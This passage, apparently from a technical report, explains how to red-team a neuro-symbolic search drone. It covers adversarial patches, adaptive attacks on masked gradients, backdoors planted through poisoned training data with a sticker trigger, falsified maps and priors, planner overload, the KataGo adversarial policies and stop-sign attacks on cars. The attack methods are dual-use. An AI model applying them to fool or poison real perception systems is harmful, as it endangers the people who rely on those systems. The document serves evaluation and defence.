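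The two-object error might not even help the thief. A Jeep is less than 5 metres long, so if the drone recognised either half as a car and reported it, the report would probably meet the 5-metre rule used to score NEUSIS.

RAND's researchers also argue that even a much better patch would fail. If it fooled the detector in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle correctly every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. They are probably correlated, as with the red tarpaulin, so the detector may miss the vehicle until the drone changes its angle.

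The experiment also does not show that patches cannot work from above 100 feet. The researchers made one patch robust to changes in scale, but a determined attacker would try many more designs. Two of the detectors were trained on satellite images of urban areas, and one of these often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. A search drone may also fly below 100 feet, where the patches had some effect.

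### How weak attacks make defences look strong

When an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack was poor. Developers who test their own defence have little reason to check carefully whether the attack was poor.

One common cause of failure is a *masked gradient*. Suppose the developers of the three-pixel detector round every brightness to the nearest 0.02 before scoring the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the image and the detector looks perfectly robust. But the earlier adversarial example, (0.48, 0.42, 0.68), still fools the detector, because its values are all multiples of 0.02 and rounding leaves them unchanged. An attacker can find it by rounding the image before scoring it but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge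 of the defence it faces.

The attack may also take too few steps. With α = 0.001, each step lowers the three-pixel detector's score by 0.035. After ten steps the score is still 0.15 and the detector reports a car, but after fifteen the score is below zero. A test that stopped at ten steps would wrongly pass the detector.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Some had steps like the rounding above, which the researchers attacked with the same trick. Others changed the image at random, and for these they averaged the gradient over many random draws,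 as for patches.

One of the two defences that did not mask gradients was *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. A network trained this way still classified 47% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which part might fail and wrote a loss aimed at that part. They began with plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed. Their attacks were simpler than the developers' own, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive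 attacks cannot be automated. A red team therefore has to budget for skilled people's time as well as computing.

### Checks that make a failed attack informative

Athalye and colleagues listed signs of masked gradients that a red team can turn into checks on its own attacks.

An attack should not become less effective when the attacker is given a larger budget, such as a bigger patch. Suppose the best patch the red team finds hides the car in 30% of test views at 20 centimetres, 45% at 40 centimetres and only 35% at 60 centimetres. A 60-centimetre patch could contain the 40-centimetre design with a blank border, so it should do at least about as well. The search at 60 centimetres must have gone wrong, and the red team cannot trust its other results until it knows why. Similarly, an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.

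A working attack always succeeds when it can change every pixel without limit, because it can replace the red car with an empty driveway. An attack program that fails to make the car disappear under those conditions is faulty, so its failure at ε = 8/255 is not evidence that the learned component is robust.

Attacks that use the gradient should also succeed at least as often as those that don't, because an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. If a random search through 100,000 small changes finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the gradient is probably misleading.

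*k-Winners-Take-All*, one of the thirteen defences, shows why this check matters. It sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump and the gradient becomes useless. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one such network at 18.50% accuracy under its standard set of attacks. Further attacks, mainly 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced this to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a different version to 0.16%.

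In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of these signs and still be weak, because the signs do not cover every kind of masked gradient. They were responding to researchers who had begun to treat the signs as a complete test and accept any defence that passed. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete. The checks can expose a bad attack, but a better one may exist even when they find no problem. Ruling that out would take a mathematical guarantee, or certified robustness, which is discussed later with the other proofs.

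### The state of defences in 2026

Early results were hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks and settings. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began before ANSR, addressed this with Armory, an open-source test bed. An Armory configuration file specifies the data, model, defence, attack and measures, so another team can repeat the evaluation.

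RobustBench is narrower and ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. In April 2026, the best classifier on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. Defences have improved a good deal since adversarial training as published in 2018, which scored 44.04% under attack, but the best classifier still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images. On the harder CIFAR-100 task, the best accuracy under attack was 42.66%.

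Developers can adapt their models to a fixed set of attacks. *RobustBench* therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which have already changed the ranking on its leaderboard. The model MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack that used a more suitable gradient reduced its score to 73.10%, and it is now second.

Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a closely similar architecture. A drone with a hardened detector might therefore miss more cars when nobody is attacking it. The red team should ask the developers for the undefended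 detector as a baseline, since most papers on robust models don't report one.

Benchmarks such as RobustBench test models against small changes to pixels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training against such changes scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. A detector with an excellent score on RobustBench may therefore be no harder to fool with a patch.

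Evaluation has become harder as researchers have moved to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved, and that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Text attacks have no natural counterpart to ε, the limit on pixel changes, and someone has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful. People still find better attacks than automated searches do. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that researchers are at last tackling real security problems instead of toy ones, but they doubt that anyone can track progress on problems so poorly defined.

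The red-car drone is easier to evaluate in this respect, because a reported position is either within 5 metres of the car or not. It would be harder to evaluate if its developers added a language model to interpret the operator's briefing. The red team would then have to decide which misleading briefings are fair tests and which would confuse a person too.

### Would a real opponent bother?

RAND's researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers suggest. An attacker needs a lot of knowledge about the target system and has little control over how the sensor sees the object, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide it.

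Their tests on speech illustrate the last point. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription, not speaker identification. Still, a red team that tests only sophisticated attacks on the drone may overlook that a £10 car cover hides a vehicle better than an adversarial patch does.

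Simple attacks can be easy to counter once the defender knows about them. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. But the defender has to notice the attack first, which is difficult when it is meant to make the detector miss something.

The study is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. It did not examine decoys, so it offers little evidence about an opponent who wants the drone to chase a van. Its estimate that patches might need to be as large as football fields applies to surveillance from much farther away than in a neighbourhood search. The researchers also expected attacks to improve, and noted that some newer audio attacks already worked over the air without access to the model, though mostly in quiet laboratories.

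An attacker who can access the drone's computers has less need for patches. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) identifies cyber access to the data, model or software as the most likely source of risk. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyber attacks on AI components are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in.

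An attacker with access to the training data could plant a *backdoor*. If the attacker adds pictures of red cars with a small yellow sticker, manipulated so that the detector learns to ignore such cars, the drone will perform normally until a car with that sticker appears. The National Academies consider it infeasible to test for every possible trigger. They suggest that testers plant their own backdoor and check whether the system's monitor flags the failure when the backdoor makes the detector fail.

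Even an attack that no opponent would use can be informative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning separate from ordinary performance, because the changes that ruin a network's accuracy often leave people unaffected. If a barely visible change makes the detector stop detecting the red car, its developers learn that it relies on something other than what a person sees.

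## Attacking the link between perception and reasoning

The planner works only from the world model, so it cannot identify false facts in that model. An attacker can misdirect the planner by causing detector errors or by falsifying the map or the briefing. An attacker can also overload the planner or create a situation that its rules do not cover.

### How one false fact ruins a search

Suppose the operator's briefing gives a probability of 0.4 that the red car is in the northern streets, 0.3 that it is in the southern streets and 0.3 that it is elsewhere. (The figures in this example are invented.) The car is on a northern driveway, and the thief has pulled a grey cover over it.

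The drone flies over the northern streets first. The detector labels the covered car as a boat, and the world model records that the drone has searched these streets without finding the target. It assumes that the detector finds the car 90% of the time when the car is there, and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability for the northern streets falls to

0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.0625

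and the probability for the southern streets rises from 0.3 to 0.47. The planner sends the drone south. The northern streets are now the least likely area, so the drone does not return to them before its five minutes are up. The run-time monitor finds nothing wrong, because the drone has avoided every keep-out zone and has plenty of battery.

The calculation and the route are correct given what the world model contains. The mistake is in the 90%, which the developers measured on uncovered cars. The detector hardly ever recognises a covered car, so its failure to report one is almost no evidence that the car isn't there, and the probability for the northern streets should have stayed near 0.4. The false fact also remains in the world model if the wind lifts the cover a minute later, because the drone is already somewhere else.

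A red team can test separately which false facts harm a mission and whether an attacker could cause them. It first runs missions with the simulator's perfect perception and changes one fact at a time in the world model, for example by deleting a car, moving it by 10 metres or marking a street as searched. This shows which false facts do the most damage. The team then looks for a physical way to cause the worst of them within the limits of the threat model. The first step takes little effort because it needs no attack on the network, but it identifies only possible attacks, and a false fact that no attacker could cause is a design weakness rather than a successful attack.

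### False maps, priors and briefings

Some facts come from the mission file and never pass through the detector, so an attacker who can edit that file can defeat a drone with perfect perception. In the earlier example of the car on the driveway, with a prior of 0.1, two reports raised the probability above one half. If the attacker lowers the prior to 0.001, it takes five reports. If the attacker sets it to zero, no number of reports is enough, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by the prior. Developers can prevent this by giving every region a small minimum prior, and a red team can check whether they did.

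A false keep-out zone is even more effective, because it removes a street from the search however likely the car is to be there.

Rules may also depend on outside data. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the landing system NEUROSYMLAND, gives the example of a rule that makes schools and stations unsafe landing sites during operating hours. A drone with this rule needs a map that labels the school, a timetable and a correct clock. An attacker who changes the label to "car park" disables the rule without altering the camera images. A red team that tests only those images would miss this attack. Defences against it, such as a digital signature on the map, are part of ordinary computer security.

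### Too much work, or no rule that fits

Planners can run out of time. A planner that compared every possible order of visiting five places would consider 120 orders, and for ten places it would consider 3,628,800. Real planners take shortcuts, but their work still grows with the number of places. An attacker who leaves ten red tarpaulins around the neighbourhood may therefore mislead the detector and, by adding places to visit, also slow the planner down.

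Judging by the timings in *NEUROSYMLAND*, an attack meant to slow the system down might work best against the step that builds the scene graph. The system took about 1.04 seconds per frame on a small onboard computer, including 557 milliseconds to build the graph and only 20 to apply the logical rules. The time needed to build the graph depends on the number of regions in the image and the relations between them. If the software compares every pair of regions, an increase from 50 regions to 200 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 19,900. NEUROSYMLAND discards very small regions, so a red team would scatter objects just large enough to be kept. The reported times come from recorded simulator images, with nobody trying to slow the system down.

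The damage depends on what the drone does when a plan is late. It might hover, continue on its old route or accept the best plan found so far. The red team should report the slowest decisions, because a few that take far too long may not be apparent from the average.

Rules also cover only the situations their writers thought of. NEUROSYMLAND's scene graph has 18 named kinds of object and surface, including grass, water, cars and dogs. Ice is not one of them, so the graph has to represent a frozen pond as something else, perhaps a paved area.

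An attacker who knows the rules can create such cases on purpose. Suppose the search drone ignores any "car" longer than 6 metres to avoid wasting time on lorries. The thief can park a trailer against the car's bumper so that the detector draws a single 9-metre box around both.

### When independent clues must agree

The same kind of rule can also protect the drone. If an opponent paints the shape of a red car on a flat roof, the detector may report a car, but the map shows a building there, so a rule that cars stand only on streets and driveways rejects the report. The opponent now needs a decoy that fools the detector and is in a plausible place. Each further check makes the attack harder, unless one trick defeats several checks at once.

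*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on road signs. The pipeline joins a main neural network, which classifies the sign, to simpler detectors of clues such as its colour, shape and content. Two kinds of rule connect them. In a *permissive* rule, a clue implies the type of sign. For example, if a sign bears the word STOP, it is a stop sign. In a *preventive* rule, the type of sign implies a clue. For example, a stop sign must be an octagon.

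The rules are not absolute. Each detector has a weight, which the pipeline learns from data. For a single type of sign, and leaving out a constant, the pipeline calculates

score = w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

and reports a stop sign if the score is positive. Here s₀ is 1 if the main network reports a stop sign and 0 if it does not. The first sum covers the clues that imply a stop sign, and the second covers the clues that a stop sign must have. Take invented weights of 2 for the network, 1.5 for the word STOP and 3 for the octagon. If an attacker makes the network mistake a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign, the score is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, and the pipeline rejects the mistake. If the attacker also fools the octagon detector, the score is 2 and the attack succeeds.

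Gürel and colleagues prove that more detectors make the pipeline more accurate under certain conditions. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n detectors of each kind. The accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is each detector's rate of correct signals and ε its rate of false ones. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, six detectors of each kind guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%. But the proof assumes that the detectors make their errors independently. If the octagon detector has really learned to respond to the colour red (a *reasoning shortcut*, discussed later), one can of red paint may fool it and the colour detector together.

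The experiments used 12 types of sign. In the attacks below, the attacker had complete access to the main network.

| Test | Network alone | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 steps | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Pixel changes of up to 32 steps | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Artificial fog, tuned to fool the network | 59.7% | 77.0% |
| Artificial fog, not tuned | 76.2% | 78.1% |
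| Physical attacks on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |

In the two fog tests, the rules raised accuracy by 17 points when the attacker had tuned the fog against the main network, but by only 2 points in ordinary fog, which probably obscures the shape and lettering as well.

The most impressive-looking result is for physical attacks. The accuracies in that test are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 images. Another network, trained on partly covered signs, reached 90% without any rules and 100% with them, a much smaller gain.

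The attacks in these tests targeted only the main network, not the detectors of colour, shape and content, and did not exploit the rules. In a further test, the attacker trained a substitute to imitate the whole pipeline and attacked that. Gürel and colleagues report gains here too, but the attacker could learn about the rules only through the pipeline's outputs. An adaptive attacker with full access would optimise one image against all the detectors at once, which is a much harder test.

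The pipeline also has a setting for the expected balance of ordinary and attacked images, which the researchers changed from 0.2 for natural disturbances to 0.8 for pixel attacks. This adjustment would not be possible on the road, where the type of disturbance is not known in advance. However, the pipeline also beat the networks without rules across 46 attacks with the setting fixed at 0.5.

### NEUROSYMLAND and the limits of good rules

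The evaluation of NEUROSYMLAND tested how the system's rules cope with ordinary perception errors, without an attacker. In 61 of 72 simulated scenes, the system chose a touchdown point for the drone inside an area that people had marked as safe. The test assessed only the choice of site, so the drone did not fly down and land.

The four competing methods succeeded in 37 to 57 scenes. The best of them, PEACE, uses a vision-language model to mark safe areas. It succeeded in four fewer scenes than NEUROSYMLAND, a difference small enough to be due to chance. SegOpticalFlow returned a site in only 63 scenes, but it was right in 53 of those, or 84%, almost the same as NEUROSYMLAND's 85%. If the drone has enough battery to look elsewhere, a method that sometimes returns no site may be just as good.

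To find out how much the rules contributed, the developers replaced the probabilistic rules with true-or-false logic. This version named a site in 71 scenes and succeeded in 58. Weighing uncertain facts may therefore help a little, though the three-scene difference could be chance. Both versions used rules and the same scene graph, so the comparison doesn't show how well the system would do without a symbolic part.

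The probabilistic rules did not always leave more room for error. A fifth of the sites NEUROSYMLAND successfully chose were within 28 pixels of an obstacle, compared with 41 pixels for the plain-logic version and 42 for PEACE.

Two of the developers' examples show which perception errors the rules can handle. In one scene, perception split a paved area into pieces and labelled a few small patches as water. NEUROSYMLAND still chose a safe site, because its rules weigh the evidence for whole regions and can tolerate small, isolated errors. In the other scene, perception labelled the paved area as gravel and some pipes as a paved area. The rules then worked from false facts, and none of the methods could reliably recover. The developers attribute most failures to such errors, and acknowledge that systematic segmentation errors limit how good the reasoning can be.

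NEUROSYMLAND also rejects a site unless it appears safe in several consecutive frames. This filters out brief errors, but not persistent ones, such as labelling a pipe as pavement in every frame. The check could help an attacker who wants to prevent a landing, because detecting a hazard in one frame is enough to exclude a site. If a poster near the site had an independent 5% chance of making perception detect a person in each frame, a check over ten frames would reject the site about 40% of the time.

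How the developers wrote the rules may add to the problem. Experts corrected the scene graphs before using them to refine the rules. This made faulty rules easier to spot, but gave the experts little chance to make the rules cope with false facts. A red team could repeat the refinement tests on graphs with deliberate errors.

### A hybrid with perfect perception: the Go attacks

In the board game Go, researchers can study a hybrid system in which perception cannot fail. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is given the exact position and rules. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search explores sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions and chooses a move based on the results. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Kautz that classes AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program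 of the same type, as neuro-symbolic.

Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers had *grey-box* access, which means that they could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not see its parameters. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

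A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a single symbolic rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

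When the researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
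|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first row shows the network alone and the others show the hybrid, so search makes KataGo more robust. But KataGo still lost most games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on a fast home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the network's estimates. If the capture is further ahead than the search reaches, the network makes the same mistake in every position the search examines.

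The adversary won even though it played poorly enough for human amateurs to beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then almost always lost, but after further training it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

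*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for another year. The second was nine rounds in which the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was causing the vulnerability. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

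| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
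| Vision transformer | Ring attack tuned to it | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new adversaries, most of which used another variation of the ring. People see little difference between these rings and can easily defend against all of them, but KataGo did not learn a general defence. The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The adversary from the fourth row needed 26% of the computing used to train the defended KataGo, and the separately trained one less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needed little computing to learn to resist any fixed attack, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

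The gift attack is particularly relevant to hybrids because it worked even though KataGo had access to the relevant rule. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. A red team that gave the search drone's planner unlimited time could likewise miss an attack that works when the planner has half a second.

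### Are hybrids more robust than purely learned systems?

A good comparison tests the hybrid, its neural part and its symbolic part separately under the same attack. *DeepWeave* (2026) does this for network intrusion detection, with an attacker that could modify only its own traffic. The rules alone were the most robust, the hybrid came second and the neural network last. The rules mainly checked properties the attacker could not alter, such as ports and protocol flags, so knowing the rules would probably not have helped the attacker much.

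Only 31.3% of attacks on the network succeeded, but its F1 score on the attacked traffic was 0.478, so it was not a reliable detector.

Evidence on other attacks is still thin. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic analysis of backdoors in neuro-symbolic systems, compares these systems with neural ones across eight kinds of backdoor and four reasoning tasks. It sets out the conditions under which symbolic knowledge improves resistance. A team at Vanderbilt University claims in a project report on SoS-VO, a security research website, that neuro-symbolic models can make network-defending software agents more robust to adaptive attacks, but gives no figures.

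Hybrids seem to have an advantage when the attacker targets the neural network and the rules use information that the attack leaves intact. The road-sign and intrusion-detection experiments both fit this description. For the search drone, a rule based on a secure street map should therefore offer more protection than one based on the car's colour, which the thief can change with a cover.

The advantage shrinks when the attacker can train against the system and exploit errors that the symbolic part inherits from the network. Search made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe from a new adversary. KataGo also had exact rules and perfect perception, which no drone has, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be an unusual case.

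If the attacker can alter maps, priors or briefings, a hybrid may be less robust than a learned system that does not use them. The road-sign, intrusion-detection and Go experiments did not test such attacks, so they cannot show whether the added protection outweighs the added exposure. A red team could test this for the search drone by comparing the complete system with a version that has no map or priors, and by giving the attacker a copy of the rules and permission to falsify one entry in the mission file.

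## Searching for failures of the whole system in operation

On a five-minute mission, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the drone's detector 9,000 images. An attack that makes the detector miss the car in one image may do no harm, because the drone detects the car again a moment later. But if the drone turns away and never looks at that street again, that one miss can make the mission fail. To find out which happens, a red team needs a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next.

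### When a fooled detector does not fool the car

Research on stop signs shows that a detector's error rate may be a poor guide to a vehicle's behaviour. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five pairings of a published attack with an object detector. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, deleting detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The rest of the driving software worked as usual, including the planner and the tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next.

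The detectors missed the altered signs between 5% and 71% of the time, averaged over the nine ranges, but the car stopped at the line in every run. A tracker typically starts to follow an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the probability that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

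The 71% figure comes from an old detector that could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same average, this detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the attack added very little.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. First, they matched the sign sizes used to develop the attack to those the camera would record as the car approached. A sign of width L at distance D has a width of s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². If the sign is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres, the car travels 20 metres while the width grows from 20 to 40 pixels, but only 10 metres while it grows from 40 to 80. Earlier attackers had given every size equal weight and so put too much effort into close views. Second, the researchers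 concentrated on distances between the point where the detector first detects the sign and the point after which the car can no longer stop in time.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, compared with 20% for one change alone and 28% for the other. In the attack on YOLO v5, a widely used detector, at 35 mph, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, while the car's violation rate rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, the same attack produced a violation rate of only 10%, even with a further adjustment.

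The original finding of no violations depended on strong braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, the stopping distance from 35 mph rose from about 20 metres to 36. The old attack on YOLO v5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another. The simulation also deleted each detection independently, whereas on a real road glare can hide a sign for a whole second, and the tracker may then drop it.

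### Memory in commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Because manufacturers keep their detectors secret, the researchers designed the attack patches using two public detectors.

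Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three test runs. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that its signs consistently fooled a commercial system, but success against one car is evidently a poor predictor of success against another.

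The researchers also found that three of the four car models stored a sign's type and position and cleared the record only after passing it. When the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, these models still reacted to the sign.

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, real signs become harder to hide and false ones easier to plant. Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker hiding a real sign must succeed every time, which has probability pⁿ. An attacker planting a false one needs to succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall 35% of the time, while a planting attack that works 10% of the time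 at each succeeds overall 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the detector.

However, memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The patches may not have suited the manufacturers' detectors. The tests also took place at no more than 5 mph, for safety. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its detector had far more chances to detect the sign than it would in traffic.

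If the search drone's world model keeps every reported car on its map, the thief has to hide the red car from every angle the drone flies past, while an opponent with a decoy van has to fool the drone from only one. If the model instead requires several consistent reports, hiding becomes easier and using a decoy becomes harder. The red team should therefore test hiding and decoy attacks separately.

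### Falsification step by step

A good drone rarely fails in ordinary test missions, so waiting for failures is slow. *Falsification* is a search for a scenario in which the system violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The tester states the requirement, turns it into a score, chooses a search method and runs the search until it finds a violation or has covered enough of the possible scenarios.

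Suppose the drone must stay at least 5 metres from a keep-out zone. The score for a run is the closest approach minus 5 metres, so a negative score means a violation. The red team varies the wind that blows towards the zone (the figures are invented):

| Run | Wind (m/s) | Closest approach (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

The first two runs pass, the second by a smaller margin. The score falls by 8 when the wind rises by 2 metres per second, and a straight line through the two results reaches zero at 5 metres per second. A simple optimiser therefore tries a slightly stronger wind of 6, for which the line predicts a score of −4. The actual score is −1, so the prediction was poor, but it led the optimiser to a violation on the third run.

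If each test had returned only pass or fail, the optimiser would have had no basis for choosing stronger wind after two passes. Corso and colleagues note that a score can also be computed from a formula in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The score for "always" is the lowest margin during the mission, as in the example, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. For instance, if the drone must at some point return to within 10 metres of its launch pad, its score is 10 minus its smallest distance from the pad. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two.

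Units can distort a combined score. Suppose the drone must also keep at least 20% of its battery charge, written as 0.2. The battery margin can never exceed 0.8, while the distance margin may be 12. The battery margin is then nearly always the lower one, so the optimiser will search for flat batteries without regard to the zone. Engineers can rescale both margins to a common range if they know what range to expect.

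### How the search picks the next scenario

Random search draws each scenario independently from a chosen distribution and needs no assumptions about where failures lie. But if one scenario in 10,000 leads to a violation, finding the first will take 10,000 runs on average, or about 35 days of five-minute missions flown one after another at normal speed. Random search also makes no use of near misses, so a run that scores 0.2 does not make similar scenarios more likely to be drawn next.

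*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the earlier runs. The model predicts the score of each untried scenario and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. One common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of the prediction minus twice its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 3 ± 0.5 for a strong crosswind and 5 ± 4 for a crosswind in fog, which nobody has tried. The values are 2 and −3, so the next run tests the crosswind in fog.

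This works well when each simulation is expensive and only a few things vary. However, it usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, so it can miss a failure that happens only if a keep-out zone becomes active during the half second when the drone is replanning. It also struggles when conditions change throughout a mission. If the wind can take one of three strengths in each second of a five-minute flight, there are 3³⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 144 digits.

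*Adaptive stress testing* is better suited to such sequences. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to earn rewards, controls the drone's surroundings. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, at each time step. The simulator then lets the system react, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Unlikely disturbances reduce the reward. In the standard version, a run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). The program therefore learns to cause failures using the most likely disturbances it can find.

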